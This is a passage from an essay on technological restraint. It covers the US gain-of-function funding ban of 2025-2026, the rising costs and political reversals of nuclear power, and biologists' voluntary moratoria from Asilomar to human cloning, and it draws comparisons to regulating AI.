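The order told agencies to suspend federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research", to end funding for it in "countries of concern" such as China, and to write a permanent policy within 120 days. Two days after the order, the NIH stopped considering new grants for such research, and in July it suspended 40 existing projects.

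Almost nobody liked the list. Britschgi reports that it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public and almost no work on viruses. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, about half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long campaigned against gain-of-function research, accused the NIH's virology staff of sabotaging the order by failing to report their own projects. Applying a broad definition literally might explain why the tuberculosis grants were on the list, but not why the virus grants were missing. If Ebright is right, the people responsible for applying the order let through the work it was supposed to stop.

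The White House missed the policy's deadline of 2 September 2025 by more than ten months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) is dated 20 July 2026. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), the NIH's director calls it the first explicit prohibition on such research.

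Under the prohibition, federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that only might lead to one of those outcomes can still get funding if a new independent board agrees that it will not violate the prohibition. Violators can lose their grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

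Much of the new system is not yet in place. The government has until 18 October 2026 to set up the board and until mid-November to issue guidance to universities, which then have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review bodies. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the system is ready, so the 40 projects are still on hold.

Private research is a larger gap. No general federal law covers laboratory safety, and federal policy mostly does not apply to privately funded work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). A university that takes federal money for the life sciences must now report any dangerous gain-of-function work it does with other funds. A company that takes no federal money has no such duty, though the government may consider its past conduct if it later applies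 for funding. The White House concedes that stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation. Until Congress passes it, researchers with a private backer can move the work to where the policy does not apply, and a future president can withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

### The difficulty of defining the research

Every rule since 2012 has had to define in advance which experiments are too dangerous. A list of named pathogens is clear, but it omits anything that nobody thought to list. The 2026 policy therefore covers all biological agents and defines dangerous experiments by what they might do to those agents. This makes it less certain which experiments are covered, because researchers often run an experiment to find out what it will do.

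The policy's wording leaves much to judgement. A project is ineligible if it carries a "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome, but only goes to the board if the outcome "could potentially" occur. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood", as judged by relevant experts, but gives no figure for either threshold. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, says the possible readings "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease.

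A broad rule annoys many people who do harmless work because dangerous projects are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 projects out of 10,000 are dangerous, and that reviewers catch 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest. They would flag 18 dangerous projects and about 200 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of the scientists they stopped would have a fair complaint. Any search for something rare has this problem. Narrowing the definition to spare the harmless projects would probably let more of the dangerous ones through.

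Wrongly restricting research and wrongly allowing it also harm different people. Scientists notice at once when they lose a grant, and patients may later lose a treatment. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) told CIDRAP that the 2026 policy would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. If a dangerous project escapes review, there is usually no accident, and without one the mistake goes unnoticed.

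Researchers applying for funding still make the first judgement about whether their work meets the definition. They must state their answer in writing, and their institution must certify it. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that claim a project is harmless, which is an improvement on the 2017 system. Purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

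### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for some two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, he told people who hoped to regulate AI that they should first ban gain-of-function research, which he considered the relatively easy case. He thought they would learn useful skills if they succeeded, and that if they failed, they would lose a dangerous optimism while there was still time.

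This research does look easier to restrict in several ways. It earns little money, the government pays for much of it, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. Yet as of 2022 no government had banned it. One participant in the discussion blamed an imbalance of interest, since restrictions threaten virologists' careers but are a minor issue to most voters. Another replied that smoking bans had overcome a similar imbalance, though they took about fifty years.

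Those who rejected the comparison replied that virology had a powerful defender inside the government. The NIH had run biological research policy for decades and did not welcome outsiders, whereas officials had no settled view on AI and were asking what to do. They also argued that if advanced AI cost more than a billion dollars to build, fewer than twenty Western companies might be able to attempt it, and overseeing them would be much easier than regulating the financial sector, which governments already do. This second argument remains good as long as the cost stays high, but the first was always weaker, since an industry with billions to invest can hire its own defenders.

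*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an essay on the same forum, argues instead that American laboratories escaped harsh rules after COVID-19 because the virus did not come from them, and that the public would respond very differently if it could clearly blame an AI company for millions of deaths. That may well be true, but blame is not always clear. In Sverdlovsk, the culprit controlled the evidence and confused competent experts for years. The American ban of 2026 also weakens the essay's claim, since the officials behind it believed the virus came from a laboratory, which remains unproven.

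There may also have been no ban because few people worked for one. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* takes the idea of a rehearsal seriously, but its writer recalls that leading biosecurity specialists had not made a ban their priority because they saw easier ways to reduce the risk. If so, the lack of a ban is weaker evidence of what governments will refuse than Yudkowsky supposed.

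The 2026 policy partly meets his challenge. The American government has forbidden its agencies to fund the research, which many people in 2022 would have thought unlikely. But the ban came fifteen years after the bird flu announcement, with a pandemic in between, and it covers only one country's public money, under a definition that even its supporters find unclear. Optimists can fairly say that resistance won in the end, but for a technology that changes greatly within a year or two, waiting fifteen years for a partial ban would be close to a defeat.

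It is also unclear whether the experience will carry over to AI. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), the political consultant Joe Borelli praises the White House for ending the gain-of-function funding and sees the same recklessness among AI developers. But he calls a similar ban on AI development too extreme, and instead asks for mandatory incident reports and an agreement with China on the pace of progress.

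## Nuclear power: how opposition became cost

Unlike opponents of gain-of-function research, who could ask the government to stop paying for it, opponents of nuclear power in the United States faced private utilities with millions of customers. They never won a national ban, but between 1978 and 2013 no American company began building a reactor that it later finished. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, forecast that nuclear plants would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, they have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s.

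### How delay became expensive

A nuclear plant splits uranium atoms to boil water and drive a turbine. It needs very little fuel, and *Resisted Technological Temptation* (Jeffrey Heninger, AI Impacts, 2023) cites an estimate that construction makes up 80 per cent of the plant's total cost. A gas plant, by contrast, is cheap to build and expensive to fuel. The owner of a nuclear plant therefore has to borrow billions of dollars years before selling any electricity, which makes nuclear power unusually vulnerable to delay.

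Opponents first fought individual plants. In the early 1960s local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and similar campaigns elsewhere grew into national organisations. These groups also went to court, and in 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to make its own assessment of each plant's environmental effects. Licensing slowed while the commission rewrote its procedures.

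The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation in 1975 and repeatedly tightened the rules. It applied many of the changes to plants already under construction, which AI Impacts considers especially damaging. An engineer can move a pipe on a drawing in an afternoon, but once the pipe is set in concrete, a crew has to break the concrete, wait for the new design and redo the work. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) lists these mid-construction changes among the reasons productivity suffered more in nuclear construction than in construction as a whole.

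Some of the new rules had little to do with protest. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation. The fire burned through cables that controlled several safety systems, and regulators later required plants to keep such cables apart. Engineers were still discovering what could go wrong in large reactors, and some redesign would have been necessary even without public opposition.

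Delay costs money in two ways, as *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) explains. The owner has to keep paying for thousands of workers and expensive equipment on site. Income from electricity also starts later, so the debt collects interest for longer.

Suppose a company builds a plant of 1,000 megawatts. AI Impacts reports a US government estimate of $7,030 per kilowatt for the overnight cost, meaning the cost if the plant went up in a single night and no interest accrued. That comes to $7.03 billion. The first thirty power reactors in the world took five years each on average, and American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long as those begun in the 1960s, so take five years as the normal schedule and twelve as the delayed one. If C is the overnight cost, T the number of years of building and r the interest rate,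 and the company borrows an equal amount in the middle of each year, its debt when the plant opens is

(C/T) × [(1 + r)^0.5 + (1 + r)^1.5 + … + (1 + r)^(T − 0.5)]

The interest rates below are invented, and the table leaves out the cost of redesign and idle workers.

| Schedule | Interest at 4 per cent | Interest at 8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of building | $0.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
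| Twelve years of steady building | $1.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Five years of building, then seven years idle | $3.2 billion | $7.7 billion |

A company that borrows at 8 per cent, finishes its plant on time and then waits seven years for permission to run it owes more in interest than it spent on construction. Opponents can therefore do the most financial damage late in a project, when the owner has already borrowed nearly all the money.

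High costs discourage new orders, and fewer orders make it harder to bring costs down, because suppliers and construction crews usually get cheaper and faster when they build the same plant several times. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, argues that from about 1970 regulation and public opposition reduced this learning, partly by discouraging small experiments with new designs. He adds that regulators are blamed when they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well. They have little reason to relax a rule, even when the people who demanded it have lost interest.

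### Learning rates before and after 1970

A learning rate is the fraction by which the cost of a technology falls each time the total amount built doubles. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculated it for seven countries that had built 58 per cent of the world's power reactors. He fitted the curve C = aX^b, where C is the overnight cost per kilowatt and X is the total reactor capacity on which construction had started worldwide. The learning rate is then 1 − 2^b. Costs had clearly changed direction, so he fitted one curve to the reactors before the turn and another to those after it.

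In the United States the learning rate was 23 per cent until the late 1960s and −94 per cent afterwards, meaning that the cost nearly doubled each time capacity doubled. France's reversal was much smaller, from 34 per cent to −28 per cent, and came two to four years later. South Korea has had a learning rate of 33 per cent since it began building in 1972.

Three doublings at the later American rate multiply the cost by about seven. The published version of Lang's *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone* reports the same increase for US reactors begun between 1968 and 1978. Heninger finds a ninefold increase between reactors begun in the 1960s and those begun in the late 1970s. Korzekwa, summarising Heninger's work, describes the increase as tenfold and attributes it to safety oversight.

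The size of the increase is much better established than its causes. Lang didn't study them, but he thinks many of them probably stemmed from public fear, which protesters encouraged from the mid-1960s on.

Lang's projection is hard to believe. He calculates that an American reactor begun in 2015 would have cost $349 per kilowatt instead of $3,881 if the early trend had continued. AI Impacts lists gas plants, which are far simpler, at about $1,200. The early trend may also make reactors look cheaper than they were, because American manufacturers sold several at fixed prices in the 1960s and lost money on them. Lang concedes that some readers will find his figures too optimistic, but he sees no physical reason why the early rates could not have continued.

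### Other explanations for the rise

American demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973. Utilities had ordered reactors on the assumption that consumption would keep doubling about every ten years, and they cancelled dozens of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Annual construction starts worldwide, measured by capacity, had peaked in 1976, so the accident cannot have started the decline. Protest and tighter rules, which began earlier, could have started it, but so could the slowdown in demand growth.

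Interest rates rose steeply in the late 1970s, which made delays more expensive, as the table above illustrates. A utility that could have survived a long delay at 4 per cent might well have cancelled the project at 8. But interest cannot explain the rise Lang measured in overnight costs, which exclude interest.

Falling productivity is harder to separate from regulation. Nuclear construction became steadily less productive, both in the boom of the 1970s and in recent projects. Some of that decline was due to design changes required by the NRC. In recent Western projects, companies have also started building before finishing the design, which is hard to attribute to protesters.

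Comparisons with US coal plants and French reactors give a rough idea of how much of the cost increase was specific to American nuclear power. US coal plants faced the same construction wages and material prices, but their costs less than doubled, while reactor costs rose sevenfold. France's learning rate implies that its reactor costs roughly doubled over three doublings of capacity. Both comparisons suggest that US reactor costs might have doubled anyway, which leaves a further factor of three or four to explain.

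Opposition could account for much of that. The French government launched its programme in 1974 without a public or parliamentary debate, and French protesters achieved much less than those elsewhere. Germany had a strong protest movement, and its learning rate after the reversal was −82 per cent, close to the American one. India is an exception, at −54 per cent, though foreign suppliers largely cut it off after its 1974 nuclear test.

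France had an industrial advantage as well as a political one. Its single state-owned utility ordered long series of reactors of the same design, while dozens of American utilities ordered their own versions from competing manufacturers. The comparison with coal is also imperfect, because pollution controls caused part of the rise in coal costs, and those controls were themselves a response to public pressure. MIT Climate's *The nuclear price tag* (2026) draws on recent work at Johns Hopkins University on low-cost construction in China, so reactors can still be built cheaply there. That doesn't show whether China's costs are low because opposition is muted or because its builders have constant practice.

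AI Impacts is unsure whether activists deliberately used the NRC to make plants unaffordable or whether the agency had no reason to care if anyone built them. From the evidence, I think opposition made reactors considerably more expensive, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of a tenfold rise in cost.

### Three accidents

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Safety planning had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, and regulators had given much less thought to small leaks that could confuse operators. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material, and nobody has found a clear effect on the health of people nearby.

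The accident still gave opponents a new way to stop a plant. The NRC now required an emergency plan, including evacuation, for the area around every reactor, and in practice these plans needed help from local officials. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that the area around the new Shoreham plant could not be evacuated in time, and it refused to take part in the planning. The owner finished the plant but never sold electricity from it commercially. The plant had cost about $6 billion by the time the owner agreed in 1989 to close it.

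The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. In April 1986 operators running a test pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods' graphite tips briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core as the rods went in, and the reactor exploded. At Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly after an earthquake, but they still needed cooling because a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A tsunami much higher than the plant's sea defences flooded the generators that powered the cooling pumps, and three cores melted.

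Emergency shutdown is a form of containment for a single plant. At Chernobyl it helped cause the explosion, and at Fukushima it worked but did not prevent the meltdowns.

All three accidents were warning events, but people in different countries drew different lessons from them. Korzekwa thinks Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, while much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them. France kept its reactors after all three accidents, while Italy and Germany gave theirs up.

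### Italy and Germany leave nuclear power

Italy held a referendum in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl. Voters answered three technical questions, on matters such as who could choose the site of a plant, and 70 to 80 per cent took the anti-nuclear side on each. None of the questions asked whether to close the existing plants, but the government shut all four by 1990. In 2008, a later government that wanted to build new plants said the exit had cost more than €50 billion. After the Fukushima accident, about 94 per cent of voters rejected the new programme in a second referendum in June 2011. Italy has meanwhile imported electricity from neighbours that generate some of it in nuclear plants.

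The German movement grew out of a local fight in the 1970s against a plant at Wyhl, in the south-west, and opposition to nuclear power became a founding cause of the Green party. No company began building a new reactor in Germany after 1982. A government of Social Democrats and Greens decided on a slow phase-out, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives. Merkel reversed course after Fukushima, amid large protests and Green gains in state elections. Germany closed roughly half of its nuclear capacity in 2011 and its last three reactors in April 2023. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, guesses that protest raised the probability of this exit by 10 to 30 percentage points.

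Jarvis (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, puts the social cost of the closures that followed Fukushima at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. His co-author Deschenes (2022) explains the method in *Out of phase*. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each German power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits. They then ran the model as if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear output, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

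Germany's coal use fell over the decade, but the finding is that it would have fallen faster with the reactors running.

An earlier version of the same research, which AI Impacts cites, estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year. It put the benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste at about $0.2 billion a year, a small fraction of the cost. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) gives totals of 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of additional carbon dioxide by March 2026. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, but its number of deaths is of the same order of magnitude as the earlier estimate implies. At 1,100 a year, the closures of 2011 alone would have caused about 16,500 deaths in fifteen years, and Germany closed the rest of its reactors during that time.

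Despite this, 81 per cent of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey. Deschenes points out that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, especially if they remember the fear after Chernobyl, but nobody can trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular coal plant. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) makes the same point about transport. More than 3,000 people a year die on French roads, yet plane and train crashes cause more emotion.

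### Nuclear power compared with coal

According to the estimates AI Impacts uses, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, gas about 3 and nuclear power 0.03. The nuclear figure includes the major accidents, and most of those deaths came from the evacuation around Fukushima rather than from radiation. If the United States moved a fifth of its electricity from coal to nuclear power, it would avoid about 20,000 deaths a year.

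Opponents can fairly object that the 0.03 is an average, and that averages are a poor guide to a technology whose worst accident may not have happened yet, but the gap is very wide. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl range from about 4,000 to 60,000. Those American reactors would kill 20,000 people a year only if they had an accident like Chernobyl every few months on the lowest estimate, or every three years on the highest.

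The worldwide total is less certain. Lang calculates that nuclear power would have prevented 4.2 million deaths between 1985 and 2015 if the world had kept adding 30 gigawatts a year, the rate of the mid-1980s. He assumes that all the extra electricity would have replaced coal, and that coal kills 60 people per terawatt-hour. With the lower figure of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, the total is about 1.7 million.

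Measured by deaths from generating electricity, the resistance mostly targeted the smaller danger. Many early opponents could not have known how much climate change would matter, but doctors had known for decades that coal smoke kills. Campaigners rarely asked for coal plants, but utilities still had to supply electricity and often turned to coal.

The spread of nuclear weapons is a better argument for the opponents, and deaths per terawatt-hour don't measure it. A country with civilian reactors has some of the skills and materials for a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But protesters were most successful in the United States, which already had thousands of warheads, and in countries such as Germany and Italy, which had pledged in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. Stopping plants in these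 countries, such as the one on Long Island, therefore did little to prevent the spread of weapons.

### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

For most of the 2010s, American reactors were closing because they lost money. Merrifield (2020), a former NRC commissioner, told Congress that owners often cited cheap natural gas, subsidised renewable power or both. Steady electricity has since become more valuable because Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine exposed Europe's dependence on imported gas, and technology companies began building data centres for AI in the United States. These data centres run day and night, and they face local opposition of their own.

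The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed for economic reasons in 2019. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy its output for twenty years, and the owner made plans to reopen it. In 2025 the NRC cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had shut down in 2022, to return to operation. That year Google also agreed to buy power from a closed plant in Iowa once it restarts.

Government policy also shifted toward nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050. According to AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, his administration has used grants, guarantees and executive orders to expand the support that began under President Biden. The Belgian parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025, and the Italian cabinet approved a bill that year to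 allow nuclear power again.

Resistance to nuclear power therefore lasted about 35 years for new construction in the United States and nearly four decades in Italy. Heninger notes that American rules seem to have slowed research everywhere, even though they applied only in America, and that countries building reactors today still use types developed before 1970. An experimental Chinese reactor cooled by molten salt, for example, follows the design of one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. He takes this as evidence that research that meets resistance in one country doesn't always move to another.

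The politics of nuclear power changed when doing without it became more expensive. Germans and Italians could afford to refuse it while gas was cheap and their neighbours had electricity to sell, and American utilities had little reason to fight for new reactors while electricity demand was flat. This kind of resistance depends on a tolerable substitute, and it weakens when the substitute becomes scarce or a rich buyer for nuclear power appears.

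The high costs have lasted longer than the political resistance. With subsidies that Congress passed in 2005, American companies began building four reactors. They abandoned two and brought the other two into service in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget. Reopening a closed plant avoids most of this expense because the plant is already built, but few closed American plants are intact enough to restart. A larger revival would need new reactors, and the industry has finished very few in the past thirty years.

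## Moratoria called by biologists: recombinant DNA, embryo editing and mirror life

Biologists have several times halted their own work, whereas opponents of nuclear power were mostly outsiders, who made reactors too expensive for the companies that wanted to build them. A voluntary halt needs few resources and can start within weeks, but it binds only the people who agree to it. Biologists called one in 1974 for recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. In 2015 they declared it irresponsible to make babies from genetically edited embryos, and in 2024 a group of them asked the world not to build mirror life, meaning organisms made of mirror-image molecules.

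### From one cancelled experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He then planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted his colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

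Pollack had reason to worry about how people would handle such organisms. Many researchers entering the field were biochemists. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes a microbiologist who recalled that they did not know the usual ways to avoid infecting themselves. Some sucked up virus cultures by mouth through a cotton-plugged tube.

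Berg's decision did not bind anyone else. In 1972 researchers discovered that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so that any two pieces cut this way will join. This made gene splicing easy, and scientists began asking for plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA that can carry foreign genes. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Berg was shocked to find some of them planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. Private promises had not worked well either. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, persuaded the agency to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed a safety agreement, and some of them broke it.

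In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself independently. They asked researchers only to think carefully before using other animal DNA, and they asked the NIH to draw up guidelines. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), they kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

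Some scientists protested, but as far as anyone knows they all complied. The halt lasted seven months.

### Matching containment to risk at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the halt without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of that group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little.

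On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how courts might hold scientists liable if somebody fell ill, and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their experiments. This frightened the audience, and Fredrickson thinks it strengthened their resolve to write their own rules. The next day only four or five people voted against the organisers' proposals. One was Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, who objected that he had not seen the final wording.

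The organisers set out the new system in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They held that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and they sorted experiments into four levels.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
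| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No sucking up liquids by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, bacteria tested for their inability to spread |

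They still wanted researchers to defer a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs and any that used more than 10 litres of culture to make something harmful.

At the meeting, the biologist Sydney Brenner championed the use of weakened bacteria. A spill matters much less if the organism cannot live outside the laboratory. The NIH later set a standard for one grade of weakened *E. coli* that on average only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so 10 litres hold about 10 trillion. Spilling all 10 litres would leave about 100,000 survivors, while spilling 10 millilitres would leave about 100. This is one reason to treat large cultures more strictly than small ones.

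An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar rules for federally funded laboratories the day after the meeting ended. In July 1976 the NIH issued fuller guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that these guidelines gave each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3.

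### Cambridge holds its own inquiry

The Asilomar participants left out the social and military uses of genetic engineering, and almost all of them had a professional interest in the research. An activist group, Science for the People, told them in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the participants did not formally discuss the letter.

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), joined the debate after Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, opposed the research, and residents packed two hearings in June and July 1976. At the first, high school students sang "This Land Is Your Land". *Asilomar Goes Underground* credits Vellucci with recasting the subject as a matter of public health in the city. This mattered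 legally because cities had long had the power to remove anything that might cause sickness. Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's public health school how he would feel if the work were done in his own town, and the dean conceded that he would sympathise.

On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended for another three. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes the moratorium as a halt to all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, which is closer to the event, reports that it covered only experiments at levels P3 and P4.

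The council also asked for a review board. The city manager explained in a letter that he had rejected a panel of supporters and opponents, and he instead appointed ordinary citizens, most of them not scientists. They concluded that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra local rules, and the council agreed in February 1977. Vellucci's amendment for a complete ban failed. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, he then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous.

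The Cambridge ordinance applied to any institution in the city that used recombinant DNA, whereas the NIH had leverage only over people who wanted its funding. In 1980, two weeks after Biogen announced plans for a plant in Cambridge, the city council revived its review board to study commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980). Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so its early rules evidently did not keep companies away. They may have helped by settling the local argument before most of the industry arrived.

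### Why the halt held

In 1974 the field was small, and its leading researchers knew one another. Scientists get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, so anyone who ignored the letter would soon have had to explain that to colleagues. The request was also modest. Berg and his co-signatories wanted to delay some experiments for a few months, with a meeting already planned to decide what came next.

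Funding did more to strengthen the later guidelines than the original halt, which nobody enforced. The NIH paid for most of the work and could withdraw its support. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation in an attempt to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease in Israel and Italy. The NIH found that he had broken its guidelines and its rules on human subjects. Although he had worked abroad, the agency could penalise him because he still needed its money at home. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, calls the penalties rather harsh, since they affected Cline's existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years.

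Scientists also feared legislation, which gave them a reason to act responsibly. Members of Congress and several state and local politicians proposed laws on recombinant DNA, though none of the federal or state proposals described by the National Library of Medicine became law. Companies did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, but Grace reports that they did so more rigorously than most universities. The companies had more money for safety, and an accident could have ruined them.

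Commercial pressure was weaker in 1974 than it would be now. Grace cites the suspicion of Martin Rees, the British astronomer who writes about catastrophic risks, that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar would be harder today because the field is larger and competition is more intense. The timing of the 1974 halt supports him, because nobody was yet selling a product made with recombinant DNA. Researchers who paused their work gave up papers but no profits.

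The claim of universal compliance covers only the scientists whom others could see. Soviet delegates attended Asilomar, and one told the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Two came from the institute directed by Yuri Ovchinnikov, who had persuaded his government to use the new genetics for weapons. There is no sign that they spoke in bad faith or knew about the weapons programme. But the assumption that everyone able to do the work belonged to one open community was true only of civilian science.

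### Relaxing the rules, and the dispute over the risk

The Asilomar organisers expected to revise their rules as they learned more, but the revisions took longer than they had hoped. By 1977 specialists had largely dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, could become a dangerous gut germ, yet the NIH did not substantially relax its guidelines until the end of 1978. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that somebody announced the change to the responsible cabinet secretary in a mock-Latin telegram, purportedly from the Vatican.

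Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed the research by two or three years at most. Walters blames the delay less on the strictness of the first guidelines than on the lack of a clear procedure for changing them, which made any proposal to relax them look like a violation. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By about 1982 little central oversight of laboratory work remained.

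Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, and scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this. Critics of the halt could point out that laboratory mutants are usually weak and that a bacterium burdened with foreign genes should compete poorly in nature. Biologists later learned that genes often move between species naturally, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed. But they did not know this in 1975, and the restrictions often covered the experiments that would have settled the question. Walters thinks caution was reasonable given the evidence. He has a good case, since a small chance of a new epidemic can justify a few months' delay even if most people expect nothing to happen.

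It is much less clear whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. The weakened *E. coli* proved hardier than its designers had believed, so one of their main containment assumptions was false. Nobody suffered, because the genes it carried were harmless. Grace also points out that merely reducing the number of escapes does little good if a single escape is disastrous. If an organism gets out about once a month and better procedures halve the rate, the average wait for the first escape rises from one month to two. That is a useful improvement if the organism causes stomach aches, but if it could destroy civilisation, the procedures delay the disaster by only a month on average.

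The people making the rules were also biased towards their own work. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had affected his own work. The scientists in the field agreed to a short halt and then to rules that let most of their research continue, so they never had to decide whether to give up a promising field for good.

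### Human cloning

Human cloning is the usual example of biologists giving something up. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult's cell. Within days, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked privately funded scientists to refrain from it too. Later that year a federation of American biological societies endorsed a voluntary five-year moratorium. Many countries then passed laws against human cloning, though the United States has never passed a federal one.

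More than a quarter of a century later, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but offered no proof. The restraint has survived in countries with very different politics, even though there is little international enforcement and the 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding.

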